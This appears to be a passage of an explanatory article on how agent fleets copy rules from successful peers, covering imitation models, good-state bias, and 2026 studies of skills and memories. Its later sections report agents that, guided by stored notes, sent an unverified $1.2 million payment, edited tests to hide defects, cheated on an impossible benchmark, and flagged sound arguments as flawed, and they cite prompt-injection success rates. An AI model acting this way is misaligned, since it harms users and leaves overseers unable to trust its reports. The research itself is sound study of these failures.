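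The general result is well established for cyclic competition. According to the review *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014), chance fluctuations in a finite population eliminate two of the three strategies, leaving only one, typically after a time proportional to the population's size. *Zero-one survival behavior of cyclically competing species* (2008) reports simulations that start with all three competitors. In populations of more than about 100, the usual survivor was the one with the weakest advantage over the competitor it beats, which the paper calls the "law of the weakest".

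In the login fleet, the survivor would be asking questions, which has an advantage of only 0.04 over email links. The same reasoning applies here because email links stay dominant for so long that text codes, the only rule that can displace questions, decline the most. But the simulations use a different updating process from copying in rounds, and an uneven start can produce a different survivor, as it did in the fleet of 10,000.

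One rule wins permanently only if lost rules never return. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025), which studies cycles among political strategies, lists whether lost strategies return among the factors that determine what a finite population does. If an engineer reintroduces identity questions into a fleet that has settled on email links, the questions spread, and if text codes also return, the turnover resumes.

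### How likely is a cycle?

Cycles are easy to find among real language models. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) compared models on a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, by majority vote across accuracy, response time and answer length. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. When they searched across combinations of metrics, they found a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

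However, that figure comes from a deliberate search for cycles. Across nearly 200,000 combinations of subject, models and metrics, majority comparison gave a consistent ranking 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for random rankings. Consistency fell to 81 percent when the majority was taken over one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics. On a different collection of 80 datasets, one model beat all the others in 61. Cycles seem to require criteria that conflict, as speed and accuracy do.

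In a fleet of agents that copy successful peers, the task types act as voters. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, similarly treated each of eight environments, such as web shopping and database work, as one voter over 25 language models. GPT-4 was the Condorcet winner. When they repeatedly removed the winner and held the vote again, they found a clear winner for each of the first six places, but after that no remaining model beat all the rest. Their environments had equal votes, whereas in a fleet the votes depend on how often each task comes up.

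A cycle among lower-ranked rules does not prevent convergence. Urbano Arellano and Wang prove, assuming no ties, that only rules in the *top cycle* can last. This is the smallest group of rules whose members all beat every rule outside it, and its combined share rises towards 100 percent. If one rule beats all the others, it forms the group by itself. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that with random rankings, the chance of a cycle approaches certainty as the number of alternatives grows. But the cycle may lie anywhere in the ranking, so a fleet with hundreds of rules may still converge even though it will almost surely contain one.

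### The most extreme belief wins

Urbano Arellano and Wang also apply their model to beliefs about risk. In each period, an agent's income is either high or low. Before finding out which, the agent can buy claims that pay out in one of these two states, at prices that reflect the true probabilities. An agent that overestimates the chance of high income buys more claims on that state, and so has more wealth than its peers when income is high. Agents compare themselves only with others who drew the same income, and copy the belief of someone who did better. A belief's score in a state is the probability it assigns to that state, divided by the true probability, minus 1.

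Suppose the true chance of high income is 60 percent. An agent that knows this scores 0 whether income is high or low. An agent that believes the chance is 95 percent scores +58 percent when income is high and −87.5 percent when it is low. This optimist beats the accurate agent in 60 percent of comparisons, so its belief spreads. A milder optimist that believes the chance is 70 percent also beats the accurate agent 60 percent of the time, but loses to the 95 percent optimist just as often.

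The population therefore converges on the most optimistic belief available. If low income were the more frequent state, it would converge on the most pessimistic one. The accurate belief disappears unless it is also the extreme one that the population converges on. When the true probability of high income moves from 49 to 51 percent, the consensus jumps from the most pessimistic belief to the most optimistic.

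Both the accurate belief and the 95 percent belief have an average score of zero. But the agents in the model are risk-averse, with utility logarithmic in consumption, so the optimist's gamble is as bad for them as a certain loss of 43 percent. They never have to learn this from the market, because prices in the model are fixed and agents do not draw inferences from them.

The accurate belief is more likely to win when there are more than two income states. It wins if the median condition holds and every mistaken belief understates the probability of the median state, because it then scores best in that state.

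In the login fleet's version of the two-state case, agents check less and less. If 90 percent of tickets are harmless and each identity question takes a little time, asking two questions beats asking three by 90 to 10, and one beats two and none beats one by the same margin. Nothing in these comparisons stops the decline at a sensible level of checking. The fleet ends up at the least careful rule that any agent has tried, and an even less careful one would displace it.

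### What near-consensus says about lock-in

When 98 percent of a fleet uses one rule, the fleet may have nearly settled on that rule or may be starting to replace it, and the share alone doesn't show which. In the fleet of 10,000 above, about 98 percent of the agents still used text codes when those codes were already almost certain to be replaced.

An operator who knows how each rule scores on each task type, and how often each type occurs, can tell the two cases apart by comparing the dominant rule with each of the others in use. If another rule beats it, the near-consensus will not last, and how long it takes to break up depends on that rule's advantage and current share. If none does, copying alone will not dislodge the dominant rule. This is the case for the shortcut in the running example, which has an advantage of 0.8. The conclusion holds only for the rules compared and the current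 mix of tasks. In the median example, if forgotten passwords rose from 40 to 55 percent of tickets, asking no questions would replace asking one.

A bad rule can do harm even if it is temporary, and the rule that replaces it may be no better. In the infinite population, text codes return in every cycle no matter how many accounts thieves steal through them, because the size of those losses isn't part of the comparison. Urbano Arellano and Wang advise paying attention to short-run dynamics when no rule clearly dominates. For a company whose fleet can spend five weeks on one rule before switching to the next, the current rule's payoff matters more than where the process would eventually lead.

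## Copying by score instead of by rank

In the fleets described so far, agents ignore the size of the gap between two scores. If they responded to it, one stolen account could outweigh nine forgotten passwords. Schlag worked out how strongly they should respond, and with that response the careful rule wins in the running example. But this works only if the scores measure the right thing and the agents see the rare failures.

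### Letting the gap decide

Under *proportional imitation*, an agent never copies a peer that did worse. It copies a peer that did better with a probability proportional to the difference in scores. An agent with score x that sees a higher score y switches with probability

σ × (y − x).

A probability cannot exceed 1, so σ can be at most 1 divided by the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. Login scores run from −50 to 10, so the maximum σ is 1/60. At that value, a careful agent that trails by 1 point on a forgotten password switches one time in 60, while a shortcut user that trails by 59 points on a stolen account switches 59 times in 60.

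The pairwise advantage now takes a simple form. On task types where rule i scores higher, users of rule j switch to i at a rate proportional to the gap, and nobody moves the other way. Where j scores higher, the reverse happens. Each task type therefore contributes its frequency times the gap, with a plus or a minus sign, and the total is

W_ij = σ × (average payoff of i − average payoff of j).

The gaps between the shortcut and the careful rule add up to 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 59 = −5 points, the difference between their averages of 4 and 9. Multiplying by 1/60 gives the shortcut an advantage of about −0.083, so the careful rule takes over.

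The same formula removes the cycles described in the previous section, because a ranking by average payoff cannot be circular. As Urbano Arellano and Wang point out, the rule with the highest average is then the Condorcet winner if no two averages are equal. In the example with three levels of checking, the fleet would adopt the full check, which averages 8.3, instead of the single question, which averages −2.7.

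The careful rule spreads slowly. At the highest permitted rate, it needs about 100 rounds to go from 1 percent of the fleet to 98 percent, or ten days at ten login tickets a day. Under imitate-if-better, the shortcut spread that far in 11 rounds.

The fleet reliably favors the higher average payoff only if the probability of copying is exactly proportional to the gap in scores. If the probability rose with the square root of the gap, a gap of 59 would count as about 7.7, and the shortcut would win by 0.9 to 0.77. If it rose with the square, the fleet would reject some shortcuts worth having. For example, a shortcut that gains 1 point on nine tickets and loses 8 on the tenth has the higher average payoff, but squaring turns the loss into 64, which outweighs the nine gains.

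Schlag proved this in general for the single-task model, in which payoffs depend on luck. He asked which rules for learning from one peer never lower an agent's expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever each action's payoff probabilities. An agent following such a rule may switch only to the action it saw, since an action it did not see could be the worst one available. When two agents with different actions observe each other, the difference between their probabilities of switching must be proportional to the difference in their scores. This is because agents see only individual results, and only a linear response to those results averages out to a response to the average payoffs.

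One procedure that passes Schlag's test does not use the peer's score. The agent copies whomever it meets with a probability proportional to how far its own result fell short of the best possible one. A shortcut user that has just scored 10 stays put, and one that has just lost 50 always switches. A careful agent, which always scores 9, switches one time in 60. The net flow toward the shortcut is 1/60 − 0.1, again −0.083. Agents change rules more often this way than under proportional imitation, which Schlag prefers partly because it reaches the same expected improvement with the least switching.

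Agents may still have a motive for copying by rank. Urbano Arellano and Wang consider an agent that dislikes being outscored by the next peer it meets on the same type of task but takes no pleasure in outscoring others. They prove that imitate-if-better is the only way of copying within a task type that minimizes this expected envy. An envious login agent has good reason to take up the shortcut after a forgotten password, because its envy depends only on scores within that task type and not on the harm the rule does elsewhere.

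### A scale on which averages mean something

Imitate-if-better gives the same result on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. Under proportional imitation, the choice of scale can determine which rule wins.

The copying rule matters a great deal in the previous section's economy, where agents insure against low income. Every belief there has an average score of zero, including the accurate belief and the 95 percent optimist, so under proportional imitation no belief gains on any other and each belief's share stays where it started.

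If the score is instead the logarithm of the ratio of the assigned probability to the true one, the accurate belief still averages zero, but the optimist now averages −0.56. All mistaken beliefs average below zero, so the accurate one wins if anyone holds it. The logarithmic scale suits this economy because the agents' utility is logarithmic in what they consume, so an average on that scale measures how well off they are. Agents who compared raw returns could not discover by copying that the logarithmic scale suits their economy.

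A login company doesn't need to be nearly so exact. The careful rule wins as long as a stolen account does the company any damage under the shortcut, whether the company sets that damage at 50 or 500.

However, some scales are too narrow to reflect how much damage a rare failure does. Suppose that customers rate each ticket from one to five stars. The shortcut gets five stars for a forgotten password and one for a stolen account, while the careful rule gets four for either. The shortcut's average advantage is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 stars, so it wins even under proportional imitation. To reverse this, the shortcut would have to score more than nine stars below the careful rule on stolen accounts, but the scale allows a gap of at most three.

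The agents also need to know the range of possible scores in advance. Schlag shows that without such bounds, the only procedures that never lower expected payoffs are ones that never raise them either, such as never switching. An engineer who estimated the range from a week without rare tasks would see only scores of 9 and 10 and conclude that scores differ by at most 1 point. Every agent that trailed by 1 point would then switch, just like an agent that trailed by 59, so proportional imitation would become imitate-if-better. In the running example, the shortcut spreads again whenever the assumed range is below 9 points.

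A wide range avoids the problem but slows the spread of every improvement. With a range of 60, an improvement worth 1 point on every ticket takes about 500 rounds to spread from 1 to 98 percent of the fleet. If the range had to cover a worst conceivable loss of 5,000, the same harmless improvement would take more than 40,000 rounds, or over 11 years at ten tickets a day.

Urbano Arellano and Wang note a related weakness. A small score gap draws agents to the better rule only weakly, and a steady inflow of other rules can cancel that effect. If a rule is 0.6 points worse than its rival on every ticket, the range is 60, and half a percent of the rival's users try the worse rule in each round, about half of the fleet ends up using it. Under imitate-if-better, about half a percent would.

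### Whether a rare failure reaches a peer

Until an agent draws a ticket about a stolen account, the shortcut scores higher in every comparison, however much weight the agents give to the size of the score gap. If a share q of tickets involve stolen accounts, a fleet that handles n tickets gets none of them with probability (1 − q)^n. The table gives this probability for five days of work, with each agent handling ten login tickets a day.

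| Stolen accounts | 20 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ticket in 100 | 0.004% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1 ticket in 1,000 | 37% | 0.7% | practically 0 |
| 1 ticket in 10,000 | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |

If the shortcut lost 5,000 on one ticket in 1,000, it would be the worse rule, averaging about 5 against the careful rule's 9. A fleet of 20 agents has a 37 percent chance of going five days without any evidence of this.

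The slowness of proportional imitation protects the fleet here. If the range includes a loss of 5,000, a lone shortcut user gains about one follower in 5,000 rounds, so the shortcut will hardly have spread before the first stolen account arrives. But this works only if the people who set the range allowed for a loss that the fleet has never experienced.

When a stolen account does arrive, the agent that lost 5,000 can learn from a comparison within that task type only if another agent had a stolen account in the same round. With 20 agents and one such ticket in 1,000, two agents get one in the same round about once in 5,300 rounds, or once in a year and a half. One of the 2026 model's more generous assumptions is an infinite population, which always contains such a peer.

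Urbano Arellano and Wang discuss a variant that shows the consequence clearly. Each agent looks at a random peer from the whole population and ignores it unless both had the same type of task. For a task type with frequency f, a useful meeting then happens with probability f squared. In the running example, the weights change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.81 and 0.01, and the shortcut's advantage under proportional imitation becomes

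0.81 × 1 − 0.01 × 59 = 0.22.

So the shortcut wins again, even though every agent responds to the gaps exactly as Schlag recommends. The careful rule would win only if the loss on a stolen account were more than 81 times the gain on a forgotten password, instead of 9 times. Rare tasks count for less here because an agent seldom draws one and, when it does, seldom finds a peer to compare with.

Losses that surface late are even harder to handle. If a ticket that helped a thief looks like a success when the agent closes it, the shortcut scores 10 on every ticket and always leads by 1 point. With a range of 60, it would grow from 1 percent of the fleet to about a quarter in three weeks. This is much slower than under imitate-if-better and leaves more time for complaints to come in. But agents in Schlag's model forget earlier rounds, so a complaint about a ticket from three weeks ago would not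 affect what they copy. A fleet would have to withhold scores until the outcomes were known, or correct them afterward.

### Comparing results from different tasks

If the problem is that too few peers have the same type of task, agents could compare themselves with anyone. Urbano Arellano and Wang rule this out in their main model, but they work through an example in which agents ignore task types and copy whoever scored higher. The example has three equally common task types and two rules, α and β.

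| Rule | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2.33 |
| β | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2.67 |

When agents compare results within a task type, α wins on two types out of three and takes over. When they ignore task types, any of α's scores can be compared with any of β's, which makes nine equally likely pairs. α's 0 loses to all three of β's scores. α's 3 and 4 each beat β's 1 and 2 but lose to β's 5. α therefore wins four pairs and β wins five, so β takes over.

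β also has the higher average here, but only by coincidence. If α scored 4.8 and 4.9 on the last two tasks instead of 3 and 4, all nine comparisons would come out the same and β would still win, even though α would average 3.2 against β's 2.7. Ignoring task types changed which wins the agents counted, but they still chose by number of wins rather than by average score.

The change makes no difference in the running example, where the shortcut still wins 90 percent of comparisons. In the three-task example, β gained from the mixing because its score of 5 could beat α's good results on other tasks. The careful rule never scores high enough to beat the shortcut's good results. If the company credited it with 20 points for stopping a theft, the shortcut would still win 81 percent of comparisons.

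Ignoring task types is much less risky under proportional imitation, because the average gap between two randomly drawn results equals the difference between the two strategies' average payoffs, whether or not the tasks match. A shortcut user that has just lost 50 on a stolen account can compare itself with a careful agent that scored 9 on a forgotten password, and it will almost certainly switch without having to wait for a second stolen account. The following table shows the shortcut's advantage in the running example under each procedure. A positive number means the shortcut spreads. The figures for imitate-if-better assume that agents always copy a better peer, and those for proportional imitation are in points, before multiplying by σ.

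| Whom an agent learns from | Imitate-if-better | Proportional imitation |
|---|---|---|
| A random peer with the same type of ticket | 0.8 | −5 |
| A random peer, but only if the types happen to match | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| A random peer with any ticket | 0.8 | −5 |

Ignoring task types is valid only if a point is worth the same on every type of task and agents draw their tasks from the same mix whichever rule they use. If the mix differs between rules, even an exactly measured average score is misleading.

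### Rules that take credit for good times

Economists met this problem when they asked whether households could learn to save sensibly by trial and error. In *Rules of Thumb versus Dynamic Programming*, Uhlig and Lettau (1999) studied a decision maker who judges several rules of thumb by their average past results, where each rule covers only some situations. They found that this can favor rules that apply only in good situations, an effect they call good-state bias.

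The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A household has good months and lean months, equally often. Its prudent rule covers both and saves part of a good month's income. Counting later consequences, this rule is worth 10 in a good month and 4 in a lean one, so it averages 7. A second rule, to spend everything, covers only good months and is worth 8 in them. The prudent rule is better in a good month, but the household compares the averages, 8 and 7, and spends everything. From then on it uses the prudent rule only in lean months, so as the household learns, that rule's average falls towards 4, even though it is still the better rule in good months.

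In the model in *Adaptive Consumption Behavior* (Howitt and Özak, 2009), each rule has a "strength". After the household uses a rule, it moves that rule's strength part of the way towards a target, which is the satisfaction the household got at once plus the discounted strength of whichever rule it used next. The second term is meant to represent the future. But a rule's strength is a single number for all the situations it covers, so this term hardly changes when the household enters the next month with no money. The strength of a rule that spends too much therefore reflects little of the harm it does later.

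Lettau and Uhlig wanted to explain why people spend more out of a temporary rise in income than they would if they planned ahead. *Rule of Thumb and Dynamic Programming* (1995), an earlier version of their paper, shows that households that learn in this way can do this even when the best rule is among those they try. A bad decision in good times can "feel better" than a good decision in bad times.

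To correct the bias, the household would have to judge each result against what it could have expected in that situation. It would need to know the value V(w) of having wealth w, which satisfies

V(w) = max over c ≤ w of [u(c) + δ × E V(R × (w − c) + y)].

Here c is spending now, u(c) is the satisfaction it brings, δ is the weight on the next period, R is the return on savings, and y is next period's uncertain income. E is the average over y. V appears on both sides because the value of money left over depends on how well the household will spend it later. The correction requires finding V, which economists call solving the dynamic program, and the rules of thumb were supposed to replace that solution. A household that had found V would know the best amount to spend at every level of wealth and would have no need to compare rules of thumb.

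Testing each rule at length helps little. Howitt and Özak report that two other economists, Allen and Carroll, had simulated consumers try each rule long enough to measure its value. The consumers needed 4 million periods to find a nearly optimal rule at least 85 percent of the time.

Howitt and Özak had more success without using overall scores. Their consumer compares the value of a little more spending last period with the value of a little more spending now, and adjusts its rule if the two differ. This comparison shows whether the consumer spent too much or too little given its wealth, so the rule isn't favored just because a period went well. Within 500 periods, the consumer has a more than 90 percent chance of cutting its loss below half a percent of consumption. When consumers can imitate one another as well as correct their own rules, this takes fewer than 100 periods in some versions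 of the model.

In a login fleet, good-state bias appears when some agents get easier tickets. Suppose half of the agents use the shortcut, and the company sends them tickets of which only 1 percent involve stolen accounts. The careful agents get the rest, of which 19 percent involve stolen accounts, so the rate across the fleet is still 10 percent. The shortcut users average 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 9.4, while the careful agents average 9. Under proportional imitation without task types, agents therefore move to the shortcut, although it would average only 4 if everyone used it on the full mix.

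Comparing agents only within task types would narrowly save the careful rule in this case. Careful agents with forgotten passwords move towards the shortcut at a rate of 0.22, and shortcut users with stolen accounts move the other way at 0.28 (both before multiplying by σ). Sorting tickets by type therefore makes rare failures harder to observe when tickets arrive at random, but it guards against misleadingly high averages when they don't. It also requires someone to find out eventually which tickets were stolen accounts, since shortcut users never ask.

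Login tickets are simpler than household saving in one respect, because handling one ticket usually doesn't affect the next. When it does, the dynamic problem returns. An agent that closes a ticket too quickly may cause a complaint that a sibling has to handle. The sibling then has a difficult ticket and a poor score, while the agent that caused the complaint looks like the one to copy. To count the harm against the right agent, the company would have to estimate how much harm the complaint does, which depends on how well the sibling handles it.

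### How many peers to ask

*Word-of-Mouth Communication and Social Learning* (Ellison and Fudenberg, 1995), the classic paper on this question, models people who choose between two options after hearing how others fared. In the model, everyone is more likely to end up making the same choice when people communicate less, and the population tends to settle on the better option when each person asks only a few others. These results are surprising because an agent that hears from more peers can average their results before it compares rules, and the larger sample ought to bring it closer to the true averages.

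Small samples help because a person who asks one or two others often hears about only one option, usually the popular one. An option tends to be popular because it did well in the past, so the person's choice partly reflects earlier rounds. Someone who asks many people hears about both options and follows whichever did better most recently, which keeps both in use.

With one peer per agent, the login fleet also reaches consensus quickly, but on the shortcut. Suppose each agent instead asks 20 random peers with any kind of ticket, averages the results for each rule, including its own result, and adopts the rule with the higher average. One stolen account in a sample this small is enough to pull the shortcut's average below 9. While most of the fleet uses the shortcut, nearly every sample has enough shortcut results to include a stolen account, so the careful rule spreads. As the shortcut becomes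 less common, each agent sees fewer results from it, and those are more likely to all be good. By this calculation, the fleet settles with about 41 percent of agents on the shortcut and an average payoff of about 7.

Asking only a few peers works well when the better option usually wins a single comparison. The careful rule loses nine out of ten such comparisons, so its agents need samples large enough to include a failure of the shortcut. An agent must collect 7 shortcut results to have an even chance of seeing at least one stolen account if such tickets make up 10 percent of the total, and 693 if they make up one in 1,000.

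Schlag showed that an agent that sees several peers must sometimes copy the second most successful, though less often than the most successful. In the login fleet, the top scorer in almost any sample is an agent that used the shortcut on a forgotten-password ticket, and the careful agents score next highest. If agents copied only the top scorer, they would almost never copy a careful agent unless everyone in the sample had the same rare type of ticket.

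Agents can also consider how many peers use each rule. In *Rules of Thumb for Social Learning* (1993), Ellison and Fudenberg found that people who ignore past data can still make fairly efficient choices in the long run if they tend to follow the more popular technology, although a superior new technology may spread slowly at first. Popularity helps in their model because it reflects the technologies' past performance. In a fleet that has been copying by rank, popularity reflects how often each rule won, which favors the shortcut because it won nine times out of ten.

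## Skills and memories taken from successful runs

Agents in the copying models apply an adopted rule to every type of task, but real agents could be more selective. A login agent that has loaded a skill for forgotten passwords might notice signs of a stolen account and set the skill aside. In experiments from 2026, agents often failed to do this, even when the skill or memory was an accurate record of what had worked before.

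### How a success becomes a skill

*When Not to Imitate* examines the usual way of building skills, in which a language model reads the log of a successful run and writes down a goal, a procedure and the tools the agent used. For the login agents, the goal might be to restore a customer's access, the procedure to send a reset link to the address on file, and the tool an email account.

When a new task arrives, the system scores every stored skill:

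score = a × similarity in meaning + b × overlap in tools + c × overlap in steps and goals,

where a, b and c are fixed weights. The highest-scoring skills go into the agent's context. All three terms measure resemblance, and none measures whether the procedure suits the task. A customer who has lost an account to a thief and a customer who has forgotten a password both write that they cannot log in, so the shortcut scores well on either ticket.

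### The skill imitation trap

The researchers looked at the model just before it named a tool. At that moment, the model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. The *wrong-tool margin* is

highest logit among similar but wrong tools − highest logit among the correct tool and the option of using none.

The researchers measured how strongly the model leaned toward a wrong tool when a stored skill resembled the task but did not apply. A positive margin means the model favored the wrong tool, and each additional point multiplies the odds of the wrong tool over the right choice by about 2.7. The margin was already 7.31 without any skills. Adding two skills derived from successful runs raised it to 10.71, which multiplied those odds by roughly 30. The paper calls this the *skill imitation trap*.

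The researchers then added four fields to each skill: when it applies, warning signs, actions to avoid, and ways to recover from a failure. With two of these skills, the margin fell to 2.26. Part of this drop came from the longer prompt alone, since neutral filler of the same length lowered the margin to 6.60. Extra procedural text lowered it to 5.14, so only the further drop from 5.14 to 2.26 is clearly due to the content of the new fields. The margin stayed positive, which means the model still favored the wrong tool, though by far less.

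To check whether the model was using the limits, the researchers ran an *attention knockout* test. Attention is the mechanism through which a language model draws on earlier parts of its context as it produces each token. The researchers left the prompt unchanged but blocked attention to the limits when the model chose a tool. In a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, this raised the margin by 3.45. Blocking attention to a random stretch of the same length, or to the procedure itself, had no such effect. The model was therefore using the limits, not merely reacting to a longer prompt.

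It is less clear how much of the improvement depends on this route. The paper attributes 69 percent of the gap between the two kinds of skill to it, but 3.45 is only 41 percent of the difference between 10.71 and 2.26. In a model with 14 billion parameters, the same test raised the margin by only 0.27. The researchers suggest that larger models use the limits through more routes, so blocking one matters less. They tested only Qwen models, with extended reasoning turned off. A model that reasons before it acts might check a skill's limits more carefully, or might find reasons to follow the familiar procedure anyway.

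### Better on average, worse on some tasks

The same paper compares agents on BFCL, a benchmark of 800 tasks in which agents call software functions over several turns. Two of the benchmark's four equally weighted task groups require restraint. In one, the function the agent needs is missing, and in the other, the agent lacks information that the function requires. The table shows the success rates of the largest model tested, which has 397 billion parameters.

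| Task group | No memory | Success-derived skills | Skills with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 62.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Long context | 51.5% | 56.5% | 55.5% |
| Missing function | 50.0% | 53.0% | 51.5% |
| Missing parameter | 44.5% | 40.0% | 44.0% |
| Average | 52.0% | 53.4% | 53.8% |

An operator who saw only the averages would adopt the success-derived skills, which gain a total of 10 points across the first three groups and lose 4.5 on the last. That trade is good if all failures are equally harmful, but bad if a failure on a missing-parameter task does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as any other failure. If such tasks made up a tenth of the work and the other groups shared the rest equally, the average would favor the skills even more, and a missing-parameter failure would have to be about 6.7 times as harmful as any other before the skills did net harm. The login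 shortcut involves the same trade-off.

However, the evidence for this particular trade-off is thin. Each group has 200 tasks, so a drop of 4.5 points amounts to nine tasks. A model with 32 billion parameters showed no drop, going from 35 to 36 percent on tasks with missing parameters. That model did worse on ordinary tasks when the skills stated their limits, succeeding on 57.5 percent, compared with 60.5 percent with success-derived skills.

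AgentDojo, a security benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads, provides a second comparison between everyday work and rarer dangers. In the 14-billion-parameter model, success-derived skills raised the success rate on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, from 33 to 46 percent, but they also raised the attackers' success rate on AgentDojo from 3.8 to 6.0 percent. Skills with limits raised the AppWorld success rate to 57 percent and lowered the attackers' success rate to 3.0 percent. Every kind of skill made the 8-billion-parameter model less useful on AgentDojo than it was with no memory, although skills with limits did reduce successful attacks.

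Stating when a skill applies was not enough. With that field alone, attackers succeeded slightly more often than with plain skills drawn from successful runs, and the largest model's score on missing parameters fell to 38.5 percent. Agents also needed to know what should stop them. The researchers took the warning signs, actions to avoid and recovery notes from failed runs, which success-only systems discard. A fleet of login agents that has never noticed a stolen account would have little to write in those fields.

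### The memory trap

A memory can mislead an agent even if nobody selected that memory for a high score. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do harmless routine work and keep notes on it. They then automatically loaded the notes into new sessions with tasks that the remembered habit did not fit. They tested five Claude models and GPT-5.6.

In one experiment, an agent does a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asks for confirmation, the user tells it to stop asking. The agent finishes the chore and writes a note for future sessions. Later it receives a high-stakes task in a simulated environment. If it looks at the details, it will find a reason to check with the user first. Its instructions also tell it to be careful with risky or irreversible actions. A model rated the stakes on a ten-point scale, giving the chores a median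 of 2 and the later tasks a median of 9.

One of these tasks was a monthly payment run of about $1.2 million, set to go to an unverified account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the problem in all ten trials without memory, but sent the payments in all ten when it had a note from an earlier deletion task.

Another experiment used software tests. In the first ten sessions, the program was correct and locked, but a test still expected its old behavior, so the right repair was to update the test. Then the locked program had a broken safeguard and the test was correct, so the agent should have left the test failing and reported the defect. The researchers counted how often it changed the test so that the defect no longer showed.

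Both results are in the table. The unsafe actions come from a set of 100 everyday tasks, such as cancelling a care visit, although every note came from a coding task.

| Model | Unsafe actions, no memory | Unsafe actions, with note | Defects hidden, no memory | Defects hidden, with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 79% | 11% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 58% | 12% | 77% |
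| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 39% | 3% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 5% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 5% | 0% | 5% |

GPT-5.6 hid 36 percent of the defects without memory and 96 percent with notes. For about four out of five hidden defects, the Claude agents kept the test and changed its expected value to match the faulty output. That had been the correct repair in every earlier session. The agents learned it from their own legitimate work, without copying others' rule-breaking submissions.

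The notes barely affected Fable 5, the strongest model tested, but more capable models were not always less affected. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the specification and an agent can pass only by cheating, the notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29 to 74 percent and the older Sonnet 4.6's by 4 points.

Agents can also apply careful habits too widely. In a separate experiment, users described setbacks caused by lenient feedback, and the agents noted that these users wanted rigor. Opus 4.7 then reported flaws in 60 percent of sound arguments, up from about 1 percent. A fleet that learned caution from cases of stolen accounts might start asking customers needless questions.

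### Lost conditions and ignored conditions

Liang and colleagues distinguish two errors an agent can make with a written memory. It can lose a condition when it writes the memory, which then covers situations where the original experience doesn't justify the habit. It can also ignore a condition when it reads the memory, and act on it in a situation the memory doesn't cover.

If a login agent shortened "for forgotten passwords, send the link without questions" to "send the link without questions", it would lose the condition that the user forgot their password. The action would still be right for the tickets the agent learned it from.

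The agents' notes usually left out conditions that were in the original instructions. Model judges compared 599 notes with those instructions and rated 93 percent of the notes as broader. More precise notes would probably not solve the problem, because notes that the judges rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the broadest. Raw transcripts, which lose no conditions, also raised the rate of unsafe actions in Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, to between 10 and 60 percent.

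These results are less encouraging than those for skills with limits. This may be because a narrow note records only where a habit came from, while those skills also list actions to avoid. The skill system can also block a proposed tool call that violates the stated limits. Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same tasks.

Liang and colleagues propose several remedies, including training models to record who granted a permission and for which occasion, and having the surrounding software ask the user before the model takes an irreversible action based on a remembered preference. They test none of these. They did test whether unrelated information in the memory file weakens the effect. Adding a user profile about hobbies such as gardening changed the rate of unsafe actions by at most 5 points. Much longer profiles helped Sonnet 4.6, which then wrote fewer standing rules, but did not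 consistently help the three other Claude models tested.

### Errors that return after deletion

Deleting a bad skill may not get rid of it for good, according to Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. While the skill is stored, it shapes how an agent handles its tasks, and those tasks are logged. An agent that later looks for lessons in the logs may write the same faulty skill again. They call this *error reproduction*.

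Suppose the login company deletes the skill for immediately sending reset links. Its logs still hold hundreds of tickets that agents closed quickly with that skill, and most were about forgotten passwords, so they count as successes. The next review of the logs could easily produce the skill again. Restoring an earlier version of the skill library would therefore help only temporarily unless the company also removed or corrected the logs.

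The evidence that this happens is indirect. The researchers flagged a stored rule if the success rate was at least 5 points lower on tasks where agents retrieved it than on other tasks. They then checked whether rules derived from logs made under a flagged rule were flagged more often than other rules. They were in most of the six settings, by as much as 55 points. But agents may retrieve certain rules mainly on difficult tasks, in which case both the old rule and its successor could be flagged without having caused any failures.

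The researchers also tested a design that stores logs of past runs without storing lessons from them. For each task, the agent can write temporary guidance based on similar past runs, which it later discards. It decides whether to write guidance, and which kind, largely by comparing average past rewards on similar tasks. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus 0.05 for each extra model call. This is copying by score, as Schlag recommends, although all failures count as equally bad.

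Across three models and three benchmarks, this design succeeded on 59.9 percent of new tasks, compared with 53.5 percent for agents that stored only logs and 49.0 percent for agents that stored only rules. In each of four direct comparisons, discarding the guidance beat keeping it, by 3 to 28 points.

The paper's title nevertheless overstates its results. Agents with no memory succeeded on only about 41 percent of tasks, and agents with stored rules beat them in all nine settings, though stored rules did worse than an available alternative. In a small controlled test on 30 tasks, agents succeeded 23 percent of the time without skills, 40 percent with correct skills and 20 percent with deliberately faulty ones. Compared with having no skills, faulty skills led to about one fewer success and correct skills to about five more.

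### Mistaking a harmful step for a success

A system that learns from successful runs must first recognize which runs succeeded. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents learn only from failed runs, without telling them that the runs had failed. They checked by hand the lessons two models drew. In 20 to 44 percent of these lessons, depending on the model, method and benchmark, the model treated a step that had contributed to the failure as good practice. In one case, an agent praised an exhaustive search that had used up its budget.

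The agents also dropped conditions, as they did in the memory-trap experiments. One agent took advice to go back before starting a new search and changed it to a rule to always go back from a results page. Such distortions appeared in 20 to 35 percent of the updates.

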